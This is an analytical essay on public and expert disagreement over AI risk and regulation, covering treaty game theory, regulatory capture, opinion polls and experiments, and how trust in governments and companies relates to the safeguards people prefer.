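Suppose a government values a world in which everyone keeps a treaty at 100, winning the race to superintelligence at 120, losing it at 60 and extinction at zero. If its rival keeps the treaty, cheating is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below one in six. The expected value of cheating is 96 (0.8 × 120) at a 20% risk and 114 at a 5% risk, compared with 100 for keeping the treaty.

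If the rival cheats and the risk is 20%, a government that keeps the treaty still faces that risk and also loses the race, for an expected value of 48. If it races instead, with an even chance of winning and no added danger, its expected value is 72. So a government that sees a large danger should keep a treaty it trusts and race otherwise. A government that sees a small danger will want to cheat whether or not it trusts the treaty, unless the penalties are heavy.

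Much therefore depends on whether countries can check on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can, because training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. The main difficulty is that better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for the same result, so Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient. Such a ban would severely restrict science and be difficult to enforce.

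Both sides can find some encouragement in earlier treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but it didn't completely stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. This is only weak evidence that China would accept limits, because proposing an organization is much easier than admitting foreign inspectors to data centres. At least until there is an agreement, moderates such as Amodei would slow down only as much as the democracies can without losing their lead.

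### Whom does regulation protect?

Andreessen lists regulatory capture among the enemies of progress. The New Atlantis reports that onlookers suspected the largest AI companies of regulatory capture as early as 2023, when Altman told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government. Rules often help large companies, even when nobody intends them to. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that a week after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The market had also become 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining market share relative to smaller suppliers.

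The suspicion fits proposals for pacing better than proposals for a ban. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would end the main project of the largest AI companies, and PauseAI protests outside those companies' offices. Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Verdon founded Extropic, which designs AI chips. Since people on both sides stand to gain from the policy they favour, their motives are a poor guide to which policy is better.

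Andreessen also objects that regulators know too little. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that central planning fails because the people closest to the customer have the real information. This is a good reason to let companies decide which products to make, but not how much danger to impose on everyone else, because the price a customer will pay for a chatbot doesn't reflect the risk to people who don't use it. Companies do know more than officials about their own models, though, and a regulator without access to those models might well write useless rules.

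### Facts, causes and values

In several of these disputes, people with similar values reach opposite conclusions because they expect different things to happen. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues suggests that this is common, since it traced most disagreements about existential risk to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The study, first posted in 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently analysed the guests' statements, and a third compared the two versions with the source and produced a final one containing 1,943 conclusions. Each premise supporting these conclusions was a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment.

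The researchers then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. Facts made up 39% of the premises in these arguments but 19% of the underlying disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises but more than twice that share of the disagreements. The researchers describe the central question as whether AI is something its makers can design and foresee, or whether its abilities and failures emerge in ways they can't foresee.

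Values mattered more on other subjects. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread by themselves and whether the government should help those hurt by a change that benefits most people. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers human company for its own sake, so evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness wouldn't address his objection.

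Two people checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and had no reservations about 196. But this check didn't cover the models' later output on what the two sides disagreed about. The guests were also people one host found interesting, and many were scientists and technologists. Voters who fear AI might disagree more about values.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. It also found that the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen. Evidence might settle a disagreement of this kind, but discussion alone did little to narrow it. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

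### People who reject both sides

Some researchers think both camps exaggerate what AI can do by itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet, which they also call "normal". The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that wouldn't show the essay is wrong.

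In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan observe that many AI executives and some of their strongest critics assume that AI's abilities alone will decide what happens to society. Other people defend existing professions and institutions against any disruption. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will change more slowly. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years, so they want to find out how to make trials quicker.

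They also want to rely less on alignment, the effort to give AI the right goals, and more on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They expect capable models to be widely available, so they think a defence that depends on keeping those models from people who would misuse them would fail. The British finding that good security would have stopped nearly all of the recent AI-assisted attacks supports their view.

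But slow institutions delay AI's benefits more reliably than its harms, because a hospital has to wait for a trial while an agent can break into a computer without approval. Resilience would also help less against a system that could outwit the people defending against it. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is still far from doing open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. How long their approach remains sufficient depends partly on how long AI remains unable to do such research.

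Critics in AI ethics argue instead that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. According to TIME, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues study the poorly paid workers, many in poorer countries, on whom the AI industry depends. In Prospect, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman points to biased training data, which includes far more writing from the United States and Britain than from poor countries. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted in Häggström).

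This position is strong because its supporters can identify victims and measure the harm. Their claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms has less support. Häggström describes one study that found more attention and money going to AI ethics after the public warnings about extinction in 2023, and an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of tackling ethical problems. He says neither is conclusive, but both are consistent with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which dramatic warnings did not reduce concern about present harms. Governments might still neglect present harms, because ministers only have time to deal with some of the public's worries.

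Bristow and colleagues find that AI ethics and AI safety researchers differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to think about the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who are worst off now. Both groups distrust AI companies and support many of the same rules.

Other critics reject the terms of the debate. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole argument to science fiction of the 1990s, in which superintelligence either destroys people or makes them like gods. They call its continued influence a scandal. But ideas from fiction can turn out to be correct, as the idea of space travel did,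 and an AI system could be dangerous without meeting anyone's definition of general intelligence.

### One ideological family?

In 2024 Gebru and Torres argued that accelerationists and those who fear extinction belong to the same tradition. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance people), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarizes their thesis that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that racist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement.

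Torres's article for Truthdig argues that the two camps are closely related and calls their disagreement a "family dispute". Verdon wants civilization to capture more energy and spread through space, and leading longtermists want it to spread so that vastly more people can exist. Members of both groups would accept successors who are no longer biological. Some accelerationists also recognize the connection. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter, says that e/acc is about everything people used to discuss on the mailing lists of the extropians, one of the seven movements.

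Brennan replies that people can share the assumptions behind a conversation and still hold different beliefs. Republicans and Democrats both accept elections and free speech, so an outsider might think them nearly identical. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think AI could outdo human minds, but Yudkowsky wants to ban the development that Andreessen wants to accelerate. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to colonize space, and that longtermists and Torres disagree mostly about facts, such as whether AI could cause extinction within 30 years.

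Torres is right that many of the people who first argued about superintelligence knew each other and read the same books. That history can't show whether AI is dangerous, though, and Häggström's three steps don't depend on any view about the far future. Many people who now urge caution are also outside this group. Bannon and Rice aren't transhumanists, and neither are most of the Americans who want AI to slow down.

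Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society, so transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. That link doesn't show that discriminatory attitudes are more widespread among people building AGI than elsewhere. To show that, someone would have to compare their attitudes with other people's. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) goes further and describes an "AI cult" that wants to replace democracy with rule by the rich. Her description is commentary, and it attributes to a whole industry views that she documents best for Elon Musk.

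### Labels, money and friends

People can join a side by adopting its label. Supporters of e/acc added the term to their names online, and bayeslord called their opponents "apocalyptoids". The investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a force against "doomer movements". Studio Dirt recorded other labels, such as "safetycels" for people who put safety first, and likened them to those that teenagers once tried out online. People may choose a label to suit the views they already have, so these examples don't show that labels change minds.

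Bristow and colleagues have better grounds for concern. Research on political conflict has found that disputes become more destructive when people sort themselves into two groups that disagree about everything. This leaves fewer people who are trusted by one side but sometimes agree with the other. The researchers point to climate change and Covid-19, where such division weakened the response. Evidence from those disputes is a reason to expect the same with AI, but it doesn't establish that it has happened.

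Money and friendships could have similar effects. A safety researcher paid by donors who worry about extinction would find it awkward to say that the danger is small, and a start-up founder would find it awkward to tell Andreessen's firm that the danger is large. Both also tend to work with and befriend people who agree with them. This influence is plausible, but people also choose their funders and friends because of what they already believe, and it is hard to tell how much each effect matters.

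Observers can also mistake a different dispute for one between these two camps. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, many journalists described a battle between accelerationists and effective altruists. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, the board had lost trust in Altman and did not dismiss him over concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Altman also did not fit the accelerationist side well, since he had asked the Senate for regulation six months before his dismissal.

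## Does seeing more risk make people support regulation?

People who think AI is risky are more likely to want rules that put safety first. Some experimental evidence also suggests that learning about a risk makes people favour restrictions. But many people who see little danger also support regulation, and people who see a lot of danger may doubt that rules would help.

### An experiment in seven countries

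Most polls ask about one policy at a time, so people can support both safety and innovation without choosing between them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. It surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

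Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Because a computer assigned these features at random, the researchers could tell how much each one affected people's choices.

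The results are given as marginal means, where a feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose, averaged over the other features. People chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 percentage points, so people chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

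In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those choices don't show whether people preferred safety or innovation. In the other pairs, people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time and innovation roughly 40%, a clear preference for safety. Careless answers may have narrowed the gap a little, because about 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

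The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was more modest in India, and the small preference in China could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and governments. People in five countries preferred international rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. An AI treaty would need both China and the United States, so these results are awkward for its supporters.

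### Who wants safety most

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk for society, on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). Those who answered 5 to 7 preferred safety by a much wider margin than those who answered 1 to 3. The preference was also stronger among people who thought AI's effects were unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally.

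People who saw more risk also agreed more strongly that AI needs regulation. Political ideology and trust in government or technology firms were not clearly related to that general view. Highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers had a preference for safety over innovation that was 8.5 points smaller than that of people with none of those advantages.

The researchers randomized the proposals but not people's beliefs about risk. The experiment therefore shows that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular, but not that seeing more risk makes people want safety. A generally cautious person might both see more risk and prefer safety. Or someone who already wants to restrain technology companies might call AI risky because that supports their position.

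The risk question is also limited because someone who expects both a cure for cancer and a serious chance of extinction might choose 4, the middle of the scale. The comparison left out everyone who chose 4, and it mostly contrasted people who view AI favourably with people who view it unfavourably, rather than people with different estimates of the danger.

### Changing what people believe

To test whether beliefs about risk affect policy views, researchers have to change those beliefs in a randomly chosen group. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) did this with 993 American parents of teenagers in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*. All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they are using it. About half also read about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning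 test taken without it.

The extra information made parents considerably more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills (by 0.43 standard deviations). It also raised the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI from 44% to 57%. Because parents were randomly assigned to read about the risk, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey correlation.

Yet the information had almost no effect on how much parents would pay for a premium AI subscription for their own child. They would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. Many parents seem to have wanted everyone to stop using AI but feared that their child would fall behind if only their family stopped. AI companies describe a similar problem when they say they can't slow down alone. A person can therefore use AI every day and sincerely want the government to restrict it.

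The study was about a specific harm that researchers had measured. Researchers can't measure human extinction in a field experiment, so warnings about it may persuade people less. Wanting AI out of schools is also different from supporting limits on the companies that develop it.

A master's student at Oxford, who posted the results under the name Johanna, tested warnings about AI catastrophe on 1,200 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the others read one of three articles. One tried to frighten readers, one stressed promising ways to reduce the risk, and one mixed the two. The frightening article increased perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

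All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most. Johanna tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and so advises caution. There was also only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have caused the differences.

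*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used larger samples. In its first study, alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and a later study found a similar effect. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible development, but their article reports only the effects on beliefs. It therefore shows that warnings can make AI seem more dangerous, but not whether they make people want new laws.

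Some campaigners doubt that warnings about extinction lead to much political action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued for talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners have an interest in finding out which messages work, but they also have an interest in showing that their own approach works.

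### Would the rules work?

Believing in a danger is a reason to support a rule only if the rule would reduce that danger. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% but thinks a proposed law would remove only a hundredth of that risk. Another puts the risk at 5% but thinks the law would halve it. The second person is less worried but has more reason to support the law, because they expect it to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points, while the first person expects a reduction of only 0.2 points.

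Johanna's results fit this reasoning. People who read the hopeful article saw less risk than those who read the frightening one, but they were more confident that regulation would work, which may explain why they supported it at least as much. The link between confidence and support is only a correlation, because the study didn't assign people to believe that regulation works.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a European study, found something similar using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which survey answers help predict which others. People's views on whether the European Union's existing rules were adequate were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements for AI. People more interested in AI were more aware of those rules, but interest wasn't directly linked to support for regulation. This study can't establish cause and effect either,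 since people who want strict laws tend to find the current ones too weak.

### Willingness to take risks

Few studies measure both people's general willingness to take risks and their views on AI regulation. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues did both in a survey of about 3,000 people in Canada and the United States, reported in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*, they asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a coin flip for $2,000. Women chose the guaranteed money more often than men, and also rated AI's risks higher relative to its benefits (4.87 out of 10, against 4.38 for men).

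The researchers then varied the chance that a company's use of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. When job gains were certain, women supported the company's plan almost as much as men did. When the chance was 30%, women's support fell to 2.63 out of five and men's to 2.98. Women's support for government intervention rose as the gains became less certain, while men's hardly changed.

Northeastern University (2026) reports that women are more sceptical than men of AI at work only when its economic effects are uncertain. That fits risk aversion, but the experiment changed the average outcome as well as the uncertainty. A 30% chance of gaining jobs is worse on average than a certain gain, so even someone who doesn't mind gambling has more reason to want the government to step in. Women and men also differ in other ways that could matter, such as the jobs they do.

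So it isn't clear how much of the support for regulation comes from people like Ben, who estimate the same risk as others but are unwilling to take it. Researchers could find out by asking the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is, the highest probability they would accept, and which rules they want.

### How many people support regulation

Large majorities of Americans support AI regulation in polls with very different sponsors and methods. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults by a commercial polling firm. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey in which likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies.

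| Survey, 2026 | Policy | In favour | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Independent safety standards, even if AI development slows | 86% | 9% |
| Verasight, June | Companies must publish safety test results | 89% | 11% |
| Verasight, June | Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% | 11% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% |
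| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards instead of a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A ban on more powerful AI instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The institute favours regulation, and its wording probably helped the standards. It said the standards would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, while the "no regulation" option left users responsible for illegal activity. But even if more favourable wording for "no regulation" halved the standards' 70-point lead, they would still be ahead by 35 points.

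The last two rows show why support for a single policy can mislead. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of people chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI, but 21% chose it when they could have mandatory standards instead. Most of those who chose the ban seem to have been rejecting a complete lack of rules. Support for banning local data centers similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was data centers with AI safety rules rather than data centers without them.

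Support for a pause also seems to depend on what other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers could prove AI safe. But when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, 47% chose that and only 30% chose to stop. The surveys described the policies differently, but many people who accept a pause when a pollster suggests it would probably prefer something milder.

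### Broad support can be shallow

Some of this support may come from people who have hardly thought about the subject. Verasight's results on publishing safety tests count everyone as for or against, with no "not sure" group. But on other questions in the same survey, 35% weren't sure who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion on whose judgment of one model's safety they trusted more.

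Pollsters also seldom mention a drawback of regulation that would bother most respondents. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but slower development isn't a drawback to the 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop. A harder question would be whether people would accept higher prices, or a longer wait for a new medicine, in return for stricter testing.

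Many people do care about one possible drawback of regulation, losing ground to China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation, while 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Gallup found the same combination in 2025, when large majorities wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security and 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People may not have noticed that the two aims could conflict, but support for caution did not collapse when a Fox News poll set it against competition with China.

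Agreement on a general aim can also hide disagreement about what to do. Quinnipiac found that 91% of Americans thought it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, but one person may picture age limits on chatbots and another a cap on the size of new models. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters word their questions, whom they ask and when.

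### Other reasons to want rules

Fear of extinction can't explain all the support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 25% of Americans were not so concerned or not concerned at all that AI could threaten human survival, yet 86% supported independent safety standards. Even if the other 75% all supported the standards, at least 11% of Americans supported them without being concerned about survival, which is more than two fifths of the unconcerned group.

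Jobs are an obvious reason to support regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. He could want strict rules even if he was certain AI would never kill anyone.

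People's policy views can also change without a change in their sense of risk. In an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) had some participants use generative AI. Those who used it liked the technology more and felt no more at risk than the others, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they had seen what AI could do to other people's jobs.

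## How does distrust of government and of companies affect the safeguards people prefer?

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt it will do so well. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey by McClain and colleagues, 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, compared with 21% who worried more that it would go too far. So at least 20% doubted the government would regulate AI effectively but still worried more about too little regulation than too much.

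Economists noticed the same puzzle in other industries long before the current argument about AI. Their explanations differ, and so do the results of the few studies on AI. On balance, trust seems to affect which rules people want and who they think should write them more than whether they want rules at all.

### Why people may want corrupt regulators

*Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 article by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, compared up to 57 countries and found that starting a business usually took more official steps where more people said they had to be very careful in dealing with others. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tended to have low trust and many steps. The pattern didn't hold when only poor countries were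 compared.

To explain it, the economists built a model in which each person is honest or dishonest. Anyone can start a business, but a dishonest owner harms everyone else, for example by polluting a river, and the harm is greater than anything the business can earn. People vote on whether owners need official permission. The officials come from the same population, so a dishonest society has dishonest officials. An honest official can't tell good owners from bad ones and refuses everyone. A dishonest official grants permission for a bribe, which only dishonest owners will pay.

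Let α be the share of honest people and *e* the harm done by each dishonest business. Possible earnings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny bonus for honest owners, the average result for society is

½ − (1 − α)e without regulation, and

½(1 − α)²(¾ − e) with regulation.

The square appears because a business opens under regulation only when a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official. In the table, *e* = 2 and zero means nobody starts a business.

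| Share of honest people | Result without regulation | Result with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.5 | −0.63 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| 90% | +0.3 | −0.01 |

In the wholly dishonest society, officials charge a bribe of 0.5. Half of the owners would earn less than that, so half of the harmful businesses never open. Corrupt regulation is therefore better than none, or as Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." With these numbers, corrupt regulation remains better until about 73% of people are honest. People in the dishonest society would want even more control, because a complete ban on private business would raise the result to zero.

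In the model, regulation also reduces trust, because it gives dishonest people a chance to collect bribes and so gives families less reason to raise honest children. One country can therefore remain stuck with low trust and heavy regulation while another keeps high trust and light regulation.

A 2006 survey of post-communist countries fits the idea that people can distrust a government and still want more of it. People who distrusted their government were about three percentage points more likely than others to think a planned economy might be preferable to a market economy, and those who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely. These are correlations, and people who had done badly since the end of communism might have both distrusted the new institutions and missed the old ones, although the researchers tried to allow for that.

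The model applies only partly to AI. In it, every dishonest business is equally harmful, so even a corrupt official does some good by keeping some businesses out. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, keeping out half of the companies would help much less, especially if officials let in the most dangerous one because it had the best political connections.

### Trust in the state compared with trust in companies

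People who distrust strangers tend to distrust officials and companies too, so general distrust could make them want either more regulation or less. In *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (a 2014 working paper, published in a journal in 2015), Pitlik and Kouba argued that the effect depends on whether people distrust officials or companies more. They used surveys of more than 100,000 people in 37 mostly rich countries between 1990 and 2008. They scored each person's support for intervention from 0 to 1, based on questions about state ownership, competition and the government's responsibility to provide for people.

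Trust in strangers by itself had almost no relationship with this score, which is a problem for the earlier model. But the score was related to how much confidence people had in the state compared with companies. Someone with complete confidence in the state and none in companies scored about 0.14 higher, on average, than someone with the opposite views. Pitlik and Kouba concluded that distrustful people may want less regulation if they think officials are even worse than companies.

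But when they separated the two kinds of trust, support for intervention was more strongly linked to confidence in companies than to confidence in the state. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in companies was associated with a drop of 0.12 standard deviations in support for intervention. The same increase in confidence in the state was associated with a rise of only 0.02, which could be due to chance.

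Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, combined results from many countries and survey years and found that only confidence in companies mattered, especially in individualist countries. In his view, people see the faults of business and call for the government to step in without asking whether it would do better. He compares them to the judge in a joke by the economist George Stigler who gives the prize to the second of two singers after hearing only the first.

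If Czeglédi is right, many Americans who doubt the government's competence ignore that doubt when they ask for regulation. A more charitable explanation is that they want regulation because voters can replace a bad government but can't vote on who runs a company. Either way, these findings suggest that distrust of AI companies should affect support for AI rules more than trust in government does.

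### Four studies of AI

The clearest links between trust and AI policy come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. One set of questions measured support for slowing AI, and another measured support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centers needed to train it, and sentient AI. The analysis compared people with different levels of trust who were alike in other measured ways, such as age and income.

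A one-standard-deviation increase in trust in government was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.20 more for bans. The same increase in trust in AI companies was associated with 0.27 less support for slowing AI and 0.11 less for bans. Trust in the technology itself, such as chatbots and robots, had the strongest association of the three, with 0.37 less support for slowing AI and 0.39 less for bans.

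Other researchers found weaker links or none. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans that trust in institutions didn't predict support for developing AI (*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey also showed no clear link between either kind of trust and support for regulation in general.

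For *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (2023), König, Wurster and Siewert asked 1,025 people in Germany about the transparency and energy use of AI assistants. They separated "soft" measures, such as information, labels and positive incentives, from "hard" ones, such as legal standards and bans. People with more trust in technology companies were more favourable to soft measures, but lower trust was not clearly linked to greater support for hard ones.

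| Study | People and date | Policy | Trust in government | Trust in companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | Americans, 2018 | Developing AI | No link | No link |
| König and colleagues | Germans, by mid-2022 | Soft and hard rules for AI assistants | No link | More support for soft rules |
| Bullock and colleagues | Americans, 2023 | Slowing AI or banning some kinds | More support | Less support |
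| Lundgren and Tallberg | People in seven countries, 2025 | Regulation in general | No clear link | No clear link |

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions researchers asked. Nearly anyone can agree that AI needs regulation, whatever rules they have in mind. Trust did matter in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment when people had to choose who would write the rules. Those with more trust in their government preferred government rules by a wider margin, and those with more trust in technology companies preferred them by a narrower margin. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers hadn't planned them.

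The meaning of "trust in government" also varied. Bullock and colleagues averaged three questions, two of which were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When they used only the question about trust, the link with support for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Similarly, in the German results, people who thought politicians were competent to regulate AI were more favourable to soft rules, but trust in the government or parliament made no difference. Believing that regulation can work seems to matter more than trusting the people in office.

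The link between trust in government and support for slowing AI can reverse depending on what else researchers take into account. In the 2023 survey, Americans who trusted governments more were generally less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people who trust those see less need to slow down. Greater trust in government was associated with more support for slowing AI only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with the same level of trust in companies and in AI.

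When the researchers compared people who also saw the same amount of risk in AI, the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI shrank from −0.27 to −0.14, and the link with bans disappeared. Perhaps people who trust the companies see less danger and so less need for a ban. If so, comparing only people who see the same danger hides part of the effect of trust. Lundgren and Tallberg made that comparison too, which may help explain why they found so little. But fear of AI could also make people distrust the companies.

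The date of a study may matter because trusting the government means something different when the government changes. In spring 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The Biden administration was moving towards more oversight in 2023, but the Trump administration wanted few rules for AI companies. An American who trusted the government in December 2025 may therefore have trusted it to leave those companies alone. The change of administration can't explain the results from the other six countries in the 2025 experiment.

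The economists' prediction that distrust of companies matters more gets only partial support. When trust in government was measured with the single question, trust in companies had the stronger link with support for slowing AI (−0.21, versus 0.09). Both had weak links with support for bans. The German study suggests that a scandal at an AI company would make people less willing to rely on soft measures, but wouldn't necessarily make them demand a ban. However, that survey predates ChatGPT, and people may feel more strongly about a catastrophe than about an AI assistant's energy use.

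### Whom people trust with AI

In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator Research asked Americans the same year whom they would trust most to regulate AI and let them choose more than one answer. Independent experts came first at 48%, followed by a new government agency at 33% and AI companies at 21%.

People who chose experts may still want the government involved. An expert can find a problem but has no legal power to make a company fix it, and many of these people may have imagined experts advising officials or working for a public body.

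Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Across the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89% in India and 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries that lead in AI. Most governments have no frontier lab to regulate, so a German who trusts the German government completely still depends partly on the American and Chinese governments to prevent a catastrophe, and may want international rules for that reason. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with more confidence in the United Nations preferred international rules slightly more, although a general liking for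 cooperation between countries could explain both the confidence and the preference.

### Which safeguards suit which kind of distrust

If relative trust matters, people with different combinations of trust in government and companies should prefer different safeguards. The table below is an interpretation of the evidence, and no study has tested it as a whole.

| | Trusts AI companies | Distrusts AI companies |
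|---|---|---|
| Trusts government | Voluntary standards agreed with officials | Licensing |
| Distrusts government | Self-regulation | Outside audits, liability, open models or d/acc |

Under licensing, a company needs official permission to train or release a powerful model. Under self-regulation, it sets and enforces its own rules. In an outside audit, independent experts check what the company is doing. Liability lets victims sue for damages, so it depends more on judges than on regulators, though judges are also part of the state. Anyone can download and run an open model, so no company or government controls who uses it.

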